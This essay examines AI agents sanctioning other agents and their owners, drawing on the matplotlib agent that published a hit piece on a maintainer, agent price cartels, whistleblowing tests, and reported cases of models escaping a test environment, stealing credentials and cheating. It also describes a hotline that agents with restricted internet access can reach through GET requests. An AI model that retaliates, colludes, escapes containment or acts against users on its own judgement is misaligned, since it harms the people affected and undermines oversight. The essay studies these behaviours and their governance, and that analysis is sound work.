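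Philosophers have debated a similar distinction among human shoppers. In 2012 Waheed Hussain asked whether ethical consumerism, the use of purchases to change how others behave, is an impermissible form of vigilantism. He held that shoppers with this aim must meet democratic requirements that don't apply to those who care only about price and quality, as Fink and Schubert explain in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. One worry is that shoppers can use the same power for very different causes. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether people who may press companies to cut carbon emissions may also press pharmacies over what they sell.

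On Hussain's view, refusing to buy a camera that doesn't exist is ordinary shopping, but refusing to buy the real lens as a punishment needs a justification. Fink and Schubert call his position incoherent. Kate MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, go further and defend what their subtitle calls "market vigilantism". Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, argues that the answer depends on whether the surrounding institutions are just. If they are, people may buy as they like within the rules. Otherwise they face significant moral limits, though they may still use their purchases to bring about genuinely positive change.

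Fraud is an easy case for those who favour a broad freedom to refuse to deal. Legislatures have already outlawed it, so an agent that shuns a fraudster isn't imposing a disputed value on anyone, whereas campaigners against a pharmacy might be. But the agent may still be mistaken about whether a particular seller committed fraud.

### One refusal, a thousand refusals and nowhere else to go

A single refusal costs an honest seller about $20 of profit, and he can offer the camera to the next buyer, but a thousand refusals cost him about $20,000. If a thousand agents had each examined his conduct before refusing, he would have little reason to complain. If they all relied on one list, he lost the money because of one judgement, which may have been wrong. Each agent can still claim that it only declined a deal, but the person who keeps the list can't, because he decided for all of them.

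A restaurant critic can also drive customers away from a restaurant, and few people would call that vigilantism. But the critic gives reasons, and readers can disagree and eat there anyway. An agent that checks a blocklist before every purchase may stop when it finds a match, without looking at the reasons for the listing.

The comparison fails completely if agents are penalised for ignoring the list, as in the outlawry scheme of Leibo and colleagues. Freedom of association can't justify a refusal to deal when the agent isn't free to do otherwise, so the scheme needs another defence, such as a fair prior decision by a registrar or court. Competition law makes a similar distinction. Firms that may each refuse to deal with someone can still break the law by agreeing to refuse together.

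The reply that everyone is free to choose their trading partners is weakest for services that nobody can do without. English common law required innkeepers and carriers to serve travellers who could pay, unless they had a good reason not to. A traveller turned away by the only inn might have had to sleep by the road. A seller today similarly needs a bank account, card payments and perhaps soon a registration that other agents demand before they will trade. If the agents that control these services all turn him away, he can't do business at all, much as if a court had banned him.

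Providers of such services may still need to exclude fraudsters, but they need much better grounds than a single buyer does. MacDonald lists protections that criminal courts offer and vigilantes usually don't. The accused learns the charges, can testify and can challenge witnesses, and there are rules about hearsay. The prosecution must also prove each element of the crime separately, which matters a great deal for agents because fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false. The buyer's agent may be certain that there is no camera and still not know whether the seller lied, his agent made a mistake or an outsider hijacked the agent.

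These protections take time, and MacDonald accepts that emergencies may justify looser standards. He treats the case against vigilantism as a presumption that may not hold if the authorities are corrupt or unavailable. They are often unavailable when a seller abroad steals $280. But this is a much stronger reason to warn the next buyer than to shut the seller out of banking, because a bank usually has the time and staff to hear his side.

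### Does the punishment land on the right party?

Two further objections apply to agents in particular. One is that a sanction punishes the agent for its owner's wrong. If the seller told his agent to list a camera he didn't have, punishing the agent seems to punish the tool he used instead of him.

Leibo and colleagues would reply that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that people can separate, so a society can make an agent subject to sanctions, as a ship is subject to arrest, without giving the agent any of a person's rights. But the loss of a deposit or a good name still falls on the owner, and whether he deserves it depends on what he did.

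Who is to blame hardly matters when an agent refuses to deal. A passenger shouldn't get into a taxi with failing brakes, whether the driver neglected them or a stranger cut them. A buyer's agent can likewise avoid a dangerous seller without deciding who is at fault. A fine or a public accusation of fraud does require deciding that, because the owner of an errant or hijacked agent did nothing dishonest. The objection is therefore much stronger against fines and accusations than against refusals.

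The other objection is that nobody can hold the punishing agent to account. Human vigilantes at least risk prison. MacDonald describes a British man who received a life sentence for murdering a disabled neighbour after a false accusation of paedophilia. An agent can't serve a sentence, and Nozick's rule that a careless enforcer must compensate the innocent can apply to an agent only if some person pays. That person would most naturally be the agent's owner, who chose it, gave it instructions and can switch it off.

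### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent retaliated against Scott Shambaugh for refusing its work, and nobody could find the agent's owner. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts, and helps decide which proposed changes to accept. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes him as saying that the project had a flood of poor AI-written code and required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the changes. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down.

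The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Willison (2026) quotes the comment in which the agent linked to the post, accused him of "gatekeeping" and told him to "judge the code, not the coder".

Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set the task aside for new programmers. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to code it, so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

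Shambaugh had declined someone's work, which anyone may do under the freedom-of-association reply. The agent treated his refusal as an offence and presented its retaliation as a stand against prejudice. It was judging its own case, as Locke feared, and by a rule that matplotlib had never adopted. Human vigilantes sometimes enforce their own rules too. *Dealing with Vigilantism* (2001), an article on the problems vigilantes pose for police, notes that their ideas of deviant behaviour do not always match the legal system's.

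The target was a human who had done nothing wrong, so the case provides no evidence of how agents treat the agents of harmful owners. But it shows that an unjust punishment can persuade bystanders. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. This generally happened where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog without reading his account or the full discussion.

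The post might also persuade other agents. In a passage quoted on jmason.ie, Shambaugh wonders whether a chatbot reviewing his next job application will find the post and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. He would then lose work over an accusation no one had checked, much as a seller could lose sales when a false warning follows them from one marketplace to the next.

Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent. He later called it untraceable and unaccountable, and said that anyone could edit or duplicate it. He contrasted it with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotes that an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame, and the reporter and the site had reputations to protect.

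The agent's activity record showed that it worked for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but the record couldn't show whether the owner had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way.

The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner called the project a social experiment, apologised, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The agent's personality file included instructions to "call things out" and not to let humans or AI bully it. The owner had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and left it running for six days after the attack.

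Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned, though Willison points out that an owner could easily prompt an agent to do this. Even by the owner's account, a person wrote or approved the instructions, paid little attention to the results and made the agent harder to monitor. That is a strong case for holding the owner responsible, even without proof that the owner ordered the attack.

In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent claimed that an employer can warn, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an agent's operator can do little more than add a note to its instructions. This is a poor argument, because the operator can switch the agent off at any time.

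It is hard to tell how common such attacks are. Matias (2026) was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

Shambaugh wants AI agents to be identifiable, their operators to be liable, their owners to be traceable, and platforms to be required to enforce these rules. This would help people on both sides when one agent sanctions another. A buyer could pursue the owner of an agent that cheated her, and an honest seller could pursue the owner of an agent that falsely accused him, which neither can do while owners stay hidden.

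## Could agents end up enforcing rules that no human chose?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh enforced a rule that matplotlib had never adopted, but it acted alone. A network of agents could do the same if they came to share a private convention, a rule that agents follow and enforce among themselves but no human authority or owner adopted.

### Why a useless rule can survive

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including one that benefits nobody. The result depends on group members punishing both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

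Suppose eleven agents trade with one another under a rule that every message must end with a long code that nobody uses. Adding the code costs an agent 5 cents. If it leaves the code out, each of its ten peers fines it 1 cent, so it loses 10 cents. Obeying saves the agent 5 cents whether or not the code is useful, because the saving depends only on the fines and the cost of adding the code.

Fining also takes some effort, so the peers need a reason to do it. Suppose fining a violator costs half a cent. An agent that lets a violation pass saves that half cent, but if the nine other peers each fine it for doing so, it loses 9 cents. Once the agents expect this, they all add the code and nobody has to fine anyone. Enforcement then costs almost nothing, although the group still wastes 55 cents for every round in which each member sends one message.

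No single agent can end this arrangement, because breaking the rule becomes cheaper than obeying it only if at least six of the ten peers stop fining at the same time. The arrangement is also hard to start. If one agent began fining the others for leaving out the code, each would lose 1 cent, which is less than the 5 cents it would cost to include it. Boyd and Richerson's result therefore explains why a bad rule might last, but not how agents would come to adopt it.

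The political scientist Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) introduced the idea of a metanorm, a norm that requires members to punish those who fail to punish. One of Axelrod's examples was a lynch mob in Texas in 1930. As the mob burned down a courthouse with a Black prisoner inside, a bystander said it was a shame, and someone broke several of the bystander's teeth with a bottle.

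Axelrod also simulated 20 players who could gain 3 points by cheating, which took 1 point from every other player. A player who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheater. Players did better by not punishing, so the norm against cheating tended to collapse. When players could also punish anyone they saw failing to punish a cheater, the norm took hold in all five runs. However, José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005 and got the opposite result by running it longer or slightly changing its settings.

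Language-model agents can follow a metanorm when told to. In two of the four restaurant simulations where Warnakulasuriya and colleagues fixed the penalties, every agent ended up following one. But the researchers wrote the metanorm strategy themselves, and the rule it enforced, ordering the cheap meal, was good for the group.

The theory also assumes that agents obey once others punish them, but some don't. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In a public goods game, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models whose results could be compared, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Agents like these would have trouble keeping any rule, good or bad, in place.

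The best evidence of AI agents enforcing a useless rule comes from simpler agents that learn by trial and error. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put such agents in a foraging game with a poisonous berry. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble connecting its effects with the berry. They did better when eating the berry was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it.

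The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of learning, probably because the extra taboo gave them more practice. A pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce an important one. But the researchers chose both taboos, so the agents did not invent the arbitrary rule they learned to enforce.

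### From refusing fraudsters to refusing strangers

A private convention could grow out of a sensible rule in small steps. The credential in this example might be a paid registration.

| Step | Why agents might take it | Closest observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Refuse sellers who have been proved to be fraudsters | It prevents losses | Agents in Ng and Shen's market could cut links with cheats, and honest agents did better |
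| 2. Refuse sellers without a certain credential | Most fraudsters lack it, and checking takes no time | Some banks block customers' agents whose authority they can't check, but people made that decision |
| 3. Refuse agents that deal with such sellers | They might pass on bad goods or false information | Agents punished non-punishers when researchers told them to |
| 4. Keep refusing after fraudsters have bought the credential too | Any agent that stopped would lose its own trading partners | Learning agents enforced a useless taboo that researchers had set |

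The full sequence is an inference, because each observation covers part of one step and no experiment appears to have followed agents through all four steps.

People who run networks have taken some of these steps. Email providers first blocked known spammers, and since 2024 Google and Yahoo have also required senders to authenticate their messages. In 2023, some administrators on the fediverse, the network of independently run social media servers, planned to block both Meta's Threads app and any server that stayed connected to it, which is the third step. People made these decisions openly, so others could dispute them. But agents could take the same steps without anyone deciding to, because each step saves the agent a little trouble or risk.

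The person who loses out might be a student who has one real camera to sell and can't afford to register. After the second step, she can still sell to an agent that considers the credential worthless, but after the third, that agent would risk its other business by dealing with her. Leibo and colleagues' outlawry scheme deliberately includes the third step, but only against agents that have already lost their registration for serious harm.

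Agents may also copy bad conduct just because it is common. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that reasoned they should continue an unauthorised activity because their peers were doing it.

### Do agents agree on rules without being told to?

The second step requires many agents to settle on the same credential, and language models seem to reach this kind of agreement easily. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their last five results, but nobody told them they belonged to a group.

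With each of the four models tested, groups of agents settled on a single letter, typically within about 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The groups favoured certain letters, sometimes even when the individual agents had no preference.

The preference could develop through the interactions themselves. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M started out almost evenly split. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had tried Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this added up until the whole group used M.

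A group can reverse its members' initial preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that single Llama 3.1 agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore be wrong about which rule a large group would adopt.

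A determined minority can sometimes overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always gave the other answer, and the share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the convention. One group switched without any such agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that a 3% minority could move simulated DeepSeek agents from "sadness" to "joy", but moving them back took more than 63%. In similar experiments with people, the threshold is about 25%.

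These stubborn agents resemble agents with a harmful owner, since they follow a fixed instruction whatever the others do. A company that sells credentials could run a few per cent of a market's agents and have them insist on its credentials. One person would then have chosen the rule, but the agents that went along with it could not easily find that out.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may just be reproducing what their training data contains about coordination games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice.

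*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that the models thought they were playing against a single partner. If every pair had stuck with its first successful choice, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Remembering the textbook answer also wouldn't explain why a minority could overturn a convention.

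Bin Tareaf's results give some support to both sides. Ten of the 12 small models formed conventions, but in at least five of them the agents agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, those five models settled on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. The agents then had to negotiate, but they shared a preference before they met. The minority needed to overturn a convention also varied: 20% was enough in two models, five needed 30% or more, and in two others no minority tested, up to 40%, was enough.

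The worry about drift applies about equally whether agents negotiate a rule or bring it with them from training, since no owner chose it either way. Agents that share a model may arrive at the same rule without interacting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents building a game gave a branch of their code the same name.

However, the naming experiments provide little evidence about enforcement. The game itself deducted points from mismatched pairs, so agents never had to decide whether to punish anyone. Every name was also as good as any other, whereas owners would rather not pay for a credential.

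### Who decides what counts as a violation?

In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that a legal order can rely on ordinary people to punish offenders, as long as a common public institution decides what counts as an offence. Hadfield also co-authored the berry study.

In their model, a seller has two customers and can afford to lose one but not both. The customers disagree about what counts as cheating, so if each follows her own judgement, they will often boycott him at different times. A customer who boycotts him alone gives up a useful supplier and changes nothing. If an institution publicly rules on each case, both customers can boycott him when it rules against him and keep buying when it doesn't. Each may accept some rulings she disagrees with, because a joint boycott protects her in the cases she cares about.

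Medieval Iceland had courts and an official who recited the law at a yearly assembly, but no police. The winner of a case had to enforce the judgment with help from his allies.

In the camera case, a marketplace or regulator would rule that the seller had committed fraud, and buyers' agents would then refuse to deal with him. The agents could not punish a student for lacking a credential, or another agent for buying from her, unless the marketplace or regulator had forbidden those things. If agents followed the theory, this would stop the drift at the third step.

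It would not stop the second step, because an agent can decline a deal without accusing anyone of a violation. If thousands of agents prefer sellers with a credential, the student may be unable to sell her camera even though she has broken no rule. The institution would need a separate rule, such as one requiring agents to accept its free identity check as sufficient.

The theory is also hard for agents to follow. They have to find the current ruling, interpret it as other agents do, and refuse a guilty seller even when he offers their owner a bargain. They also have to hold back when the institution hasn't ruled, however sure they are that someone is guilty. Holding back may be difficult for models as quick to punish as those in the bystander games. Anthropic describes agents as entering the market with "no court to appeal to", so there may be no institution to consult at present.

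### Whose law should an agent enforce?

Almost every country forbids selling a camera that doesn't exist, but many other sales are legal in one country and illegal in another. In 2000, a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which were legal in the United States. Yahoo challenged the order in American courts but also banned most such items from its auctions for everyone. Agents might likewise apply the strictest country's rule everywhere, because refusing a doubtful sale usually seems safer than accepting it.

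Refusing to deal with someone can also be illegal. The United States penalises foreign companies for certain dealings with Iran, while the European Union forbids its own companies to comply with some of those sanctions. In 2018, Telekom Deutschland cut off the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that if the evidence suggested the company was complying with American sanctions, it would have to prove that it had another reason. An agent that refused to deal with the bank because other agents had refused could therefore cause a European owner to break the law.

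Agents with conflicting orders can easily mistake each other for wrongdoers. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. None of these agents had a harmful owner. Agents that enforce different countries' laws could start the same kind of fight, each convinced it was stopping an offender.

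Extradition law suggests a partial solution. Many treaties allow a country to hand over a suspect only if what he did is a crime in both countries. Similarly, an agent could be limited to sanctioning sellers for conduct that is illegal both where the seller lives and where the agent's owner lives. Agents could still sanction the camera seller almost anywhere, but not an American memorabilia dealer. However, a harmful owner could move to a country that allows his scheme, and agents can't apply the test if nobody knows where he lives.

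People also disagree about who should do the punishing. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, informal rules for enforcing norms vary substantially between societies. Two owners may agree that fraud is wrong but disagree about whether a stranger's agent should shun the fraudster.

### The agent that exposes a cartel

Agents have already made at least one kind of rule that their owners never asked for. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with orders to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Human sellers who made the same explicit agreement would usually be breaking the law.

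Suppose one shop's agent refuses to join such a cartel and reports it to a competition authority. The other agents could stop supplying the shop and warn everyone, truthfully, that its agent undercuts agreed prices and leaks private messages. An agent outside the cartel would see several consistent complaints against the honest agent, which would look much like a fraudster. If agents also shunned anyone who dealt with a blocked agent, outsiders would have to join the boycott or risk being boycotted themselves.

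This retaliation is hypothetical, but a cartel has good reason to attempt it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) explains that stable collusion requires members to monitor one another and credibly threaten to punish those who break the agreement. Peer sanctions could supply both. The price cartel in the vending simulation broke up after one member caught another undercutting, and reliable punishment might have kept it together.

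Human law encourages cartel members to report the cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel. The European Union also requires member states to protect individual whistleblowers from retaliation. The owner of an agent that reports a cartel would need similar protection, because immunity from a fine is worth little to a shop if retaliation leaves it unable to buy stock.

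Hadfield and Weingast's theory suggests that, before joining a boycott, agents outside the cartel can ask which public rule the target has broken. Selling below the agreed price would not break one, and neither would reporting the cartel.

### Are agents' rules easier to correct?

Defenders of peer sanctions can reply that people also enforce bad rules that no authority chose. For centuries in parts of Europe, a gentleman who refused a duel could lose his friends and his career, even though duelling was illegal.

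Agents' rules may be easier to discover than human customs. In the study of group size, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible recent history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. An auditor could use this method to predict which credential a large group of agents would favour, but could not do the same for a town of people.

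However, these groups consisted of copies of one known model. A real market mixes models from many companies, and owners may keep their logs private. Some conventions also leave little evidence in the logs. For example, the agents that matched prices through a public list had no agreement for an investigator to read.

Reading logs, where they exist, can correct a false impression. Bin Tareaf at first concluded from the summary results of the naming games that the agents weren't negotiating. An audit of the transcripts suggested another explanation, and showing the agents the names in different orders then proved the first conclusion wrong.

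Once someone finds a bad rule, an owner can change his agent's instructions in minutes, whereas ending duelling took generations. But if other agents punish those that stop enforcing the rule, the first owner to act will lose business. A model provider is better placed to act because it can change many agents at once. Once those agents no longer require a useless code, they have no reason to fine one another for leaving it out.

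## What may an agent do on its own judgement against another agent's owner?

When an agent enforces a rule, its own owner bears the burden, no matter who wrote the rule. Suppose the buyer's agent decides that the camera listing is a fraud and moves on to another seller. The buyer's $280 is now safe. If the agent then spends an hour gathering evidence and warning other shoppers, she pays for the computing time, waits longer for a camera, and may have to answer for the warning if it is wrong.

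The legal risk could cost her the most. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A seller who objects to an accusation would therefore probably sue the buyer or the company that provides her agent. Suppose only 31% of the sellers her agent accuses are guilty, as with the single check in the earlier market example, and one in a hundred innocent sellers brings a claim that costs her $5,000. Each accusation would then cost her about $35 on average and gain her almost nothing, because she has already avoided the fraud.

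Other shoppers might gain far more than $35 from the accusation, so it could still be worthwhile for the market as a whole. But the agent would be spending her money on a public service she never agreed to fund.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, as a trustee does to a beneficiary. The companies would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated and disclose any conflicts of interest. The buyer delegated the purchase of a camera, which doesn't include policing the marketplace.

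A sanction can also hide a conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys products from competing websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. If such an agent refused to buy from a rival shop on the grounds that it looked untrustworthy, the shopper couldn't easily tell whether the agent was protecting her or Amazon's sales. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would forbid agents from favouring their provider at the user's expense.

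### Refusing an order and acting against the person who gave it

A loyal agent doesn't have to help with fraud. Under the law of agency, a human agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions but has no duty to obey unlawful ones. An employee whose boss told her to sell a camera that didn't exist could refuse, and if she obeyed, the order would not protect her from the buyer's claim. By the same standard, the seller's AI agent doesn't need anyone's permission to refuse to list the camera.

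The buyer's agent doesn't need special permission to walk away either, but for a different reason. The buyer wants a real camera, so avoiding fake ones is part of the agent's job. If she had picked the listing herself, the agent should tell her about the stock photo and let her decide. It would also need her permission to punish the seller by turning down a real lens, since she would miss a bargain.

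One way to distinguish declining to help someone from acting against him is to ask whether the agent leaves him worse off than if he had never dealt with it. A seller whose agent won't list a fake camera is no worse off than if he had no agent, but he is worse off if the agent locks him out of his computer or sends his messages to the police.

This test works best before the agent starts the job. An agent that stops halfway through a company's payroll because it suspects the manager of fraud may leave half the staff unpaid. Although the agent has only declined to continue, the unpaid workers would have been better off if someone else had run the payroll from the start.

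Refusal also may not stop the seller, who can find another agent. His first agent knows there is no camera, while the buyer's agent only suspects it, but the first agent's refusal does not warn the buyer. Under American law, human agents must generally keep a principal's secrets but may reveal them to protect someone else's more important interest, for example when the principal is committing a crime. The leading AI companies give their models less freedom than that.

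### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It gives OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. One fixed rule forbids a model to pursue goals that don't follow from its instructions. These goals include "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

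The ban applies to enforcement that the model starts on its own. If the buyer tells her agent to report the seller to the marketplace, the agent is following her instructions. If she doesn't, the agent can offer to report the seller. OpenAI gives the example of a user having difficulties with a peer, such as a colleague. The model may suggest how to approach the colleague but should never contact him on its own initiative.

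Under other rules, the user should agree with the agent on which goals the agent may pursue, how much money and time it may use, and when it must stop and ask. It may not exceed those limits even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. An agent given $300 to buy a camera therefore can't spend $1 of it on punishing the seller, as agents in Ng and Shen's market could. Hacking and deception require explicit authorisation. Even then the agent must obey the law, so the user can't simply order an attack.

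Other agents also can't order a buyer's agent to join a boycott. OpenAI wants its models to treat text from websites and tools as information, not instructions, unless the user or developer has delegated authority to it. If another shopper's agent writes that everyone must shun the seller, the buyer's agent may consider the warning but doesn't have to obey it. However, an owner delegates that authority by telling an agent to follow a website's checklist, like the one Moltbook's agents follow.

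In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reaches a similar result for a different reason. It lets Claude refuse tasks as a conscientious objector. Anthropic also accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to an outside party without authorisation, once it has exhausted other options. But for now Anthropic wants Claude to essentially rule out such reports, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society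 has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.

Anthropic's reason would weaken if Claude's judgement improved and institutions developed to handle its reports, but OpenAI's would still hold, because even a model with excellent judgement would be applying one company's view of morality.

Under the constitution, Claude should also treat instructions from an agent that isn't one of its principals as information, and may be suspicious of an agent that is hostile or ill-intentioned. If Claude learns that another AI system has gone rogue, it should tell its principals even if they haven't asked. "Rogue" here means acting outside human control, so this duty fits a disobedient agent better than one that obeys a fraudulent owner. Claude could still tell the buyer about a suspected fraud, since she needs to know before she pays.

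In the camera case, these rules and the law of agency lead to roughly the following answers.

| What the buyer's agent might do | Does it need her permission? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline the camera and keep looking | No | It is part of finding her a camera |
| Tell her what it saw | No | She needs to know before she pays |
| Report the listing to the marketplace | Yes | The report uses her time and may reveal her messages |
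| Refuse the seller's real lens as a punishment | Yes | She loses a good deal |
| Warn other agents that he is a fraudster | Yes | She may be liable if the warning is false |
| Attack his agent | Permission isn't enough | It is usually illegal |

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, partly because training can't cover every situation. The rules also don't bind anyone who uses a model from another source, whether to commit fraud or to hunt fraudsters.

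### Models that reported wrongdoing unasked

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic disclosed there that the model would sometimes act against its own users. In tests, it frequently took drastic action when users were doing something seriously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions told it to do something like "act boldly" or "take initiative". It locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it sent regulators evidence that a drug company was planning to falsify its trial data.

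Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, then wrote on social media that the model might contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something immoral. This caused an outcry. In *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, Dubach attributes it mostly to people misunderstanding the conditions required. The model needed access to a command line and an instruction to act boldly, and ordinary chatbot users had given it neither.

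Other companies' models behaved similarly. Willison explains in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench* that the programmer Theo Browne built a benchmark to run the same test on them. SnitchBench gives a model evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional healthcare company, along with either an email tool or a command line. One version of the instructions tells the model to act boldly on its values, and a tamer version leaves that out. Willison also tried the experiment and concluded, in a remark that Dubach quotes, that "they pretty much all will" report the fraud. His result was informal and doesn't measure how often each model would report it.

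*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested how an agent's instructions affect whether it reports misconduct, using a wider range of staged cases. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Encouraging the agent to act morally raised them substantially, while a more complex task lowered them. They also fell when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it obvious things to do other than report. A shopping agent comparing cameras would therefore probably report less often than a model whose only job is to read incriminating documents.

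These results make it hard to say how far the models made the reports without being prompted to. An owner who writes "act boldly in service of your values" has asked for some kind of action, even if he never imagined an email to the police. The personality file of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh contained a similar instruction to "call things out". Both instructions encourage enforcement without specifying whom the agent may accuse, or of what.

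Some models have also reported on people without being asked, as *AI Snitches Get Glitches* found in tests of agents in corporate, education and police settings.

In all of these tests, the agent reported people in the organisation or setting where it worked, so none shows how often it would report a stranger whose agent tried to cheat it. Rivasseau's cryptocurrency bank scenario also involved the agent's own employer. OpenAI's ban on enforcing the law evidently didn't stop GPT-5.2 from trying to help the injured employee in that scenario, but calling an ambulance isn't a punishment.

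An experiment by Google DeepMind in September 2026 comes closer to peer reporting. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) describes 100 agents working on a set of mathematics problems. Once one of them found a loophole, cheating spread until the agents had "solved" 34 very hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected. They audited the false proofs, warned the others, organised a boycott and filed complaints. Objectors eventually outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. To get humans' attention when complaints weren't enough, some used a tool meant for reporting software bugs.

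These agents had a stronger case for acting than the buyer's agent would. They could check a proof and show exactly where it failed, whereas a stock photo leaves room for doubt. They also shared an operator with the cheats, so their complaints didn't accuse anyone else's owner. The cheats were acting on their own account. Most of the 100 agents apparently neither cheated nor objected.

Agents were much less willing to speak up in a real incident that summer. In July 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated.

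Begeek quotes George Ingrebretsen of AI Village, a project in which agents work together in public view, as saying that about five or six agents among thousands considered raising the alarm, and none did. Even if there were only 2,000 agents, at most 0.3% considered it, compared with the 24% that objected in the DeepMind experiment.

The agents may have had nowhere obvious to send a warning, they may not have recognised the break-in as wrong, or their training may have discouraged them from reporting it. A hotline would help only in the first case.

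### Two hotlines for agents

Agents can now report to two services, which Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes as a response to a series of incidents involving agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, created the AI Contact Hotline. The other is agenthotline.ai, and Begeek doesn't name its operator.

Greenblatt designed his hotline for agents with very limited internet access. Such an agent can often still make a GET request, the basic operation a browser uses to load a web page. The agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server can read it there even if the agent can't send email or fill in a form. The idea had a precedent in Germany, where out-of-control agents exploited a weakness involving GET requests to write messages on a site called DSE Wiki.

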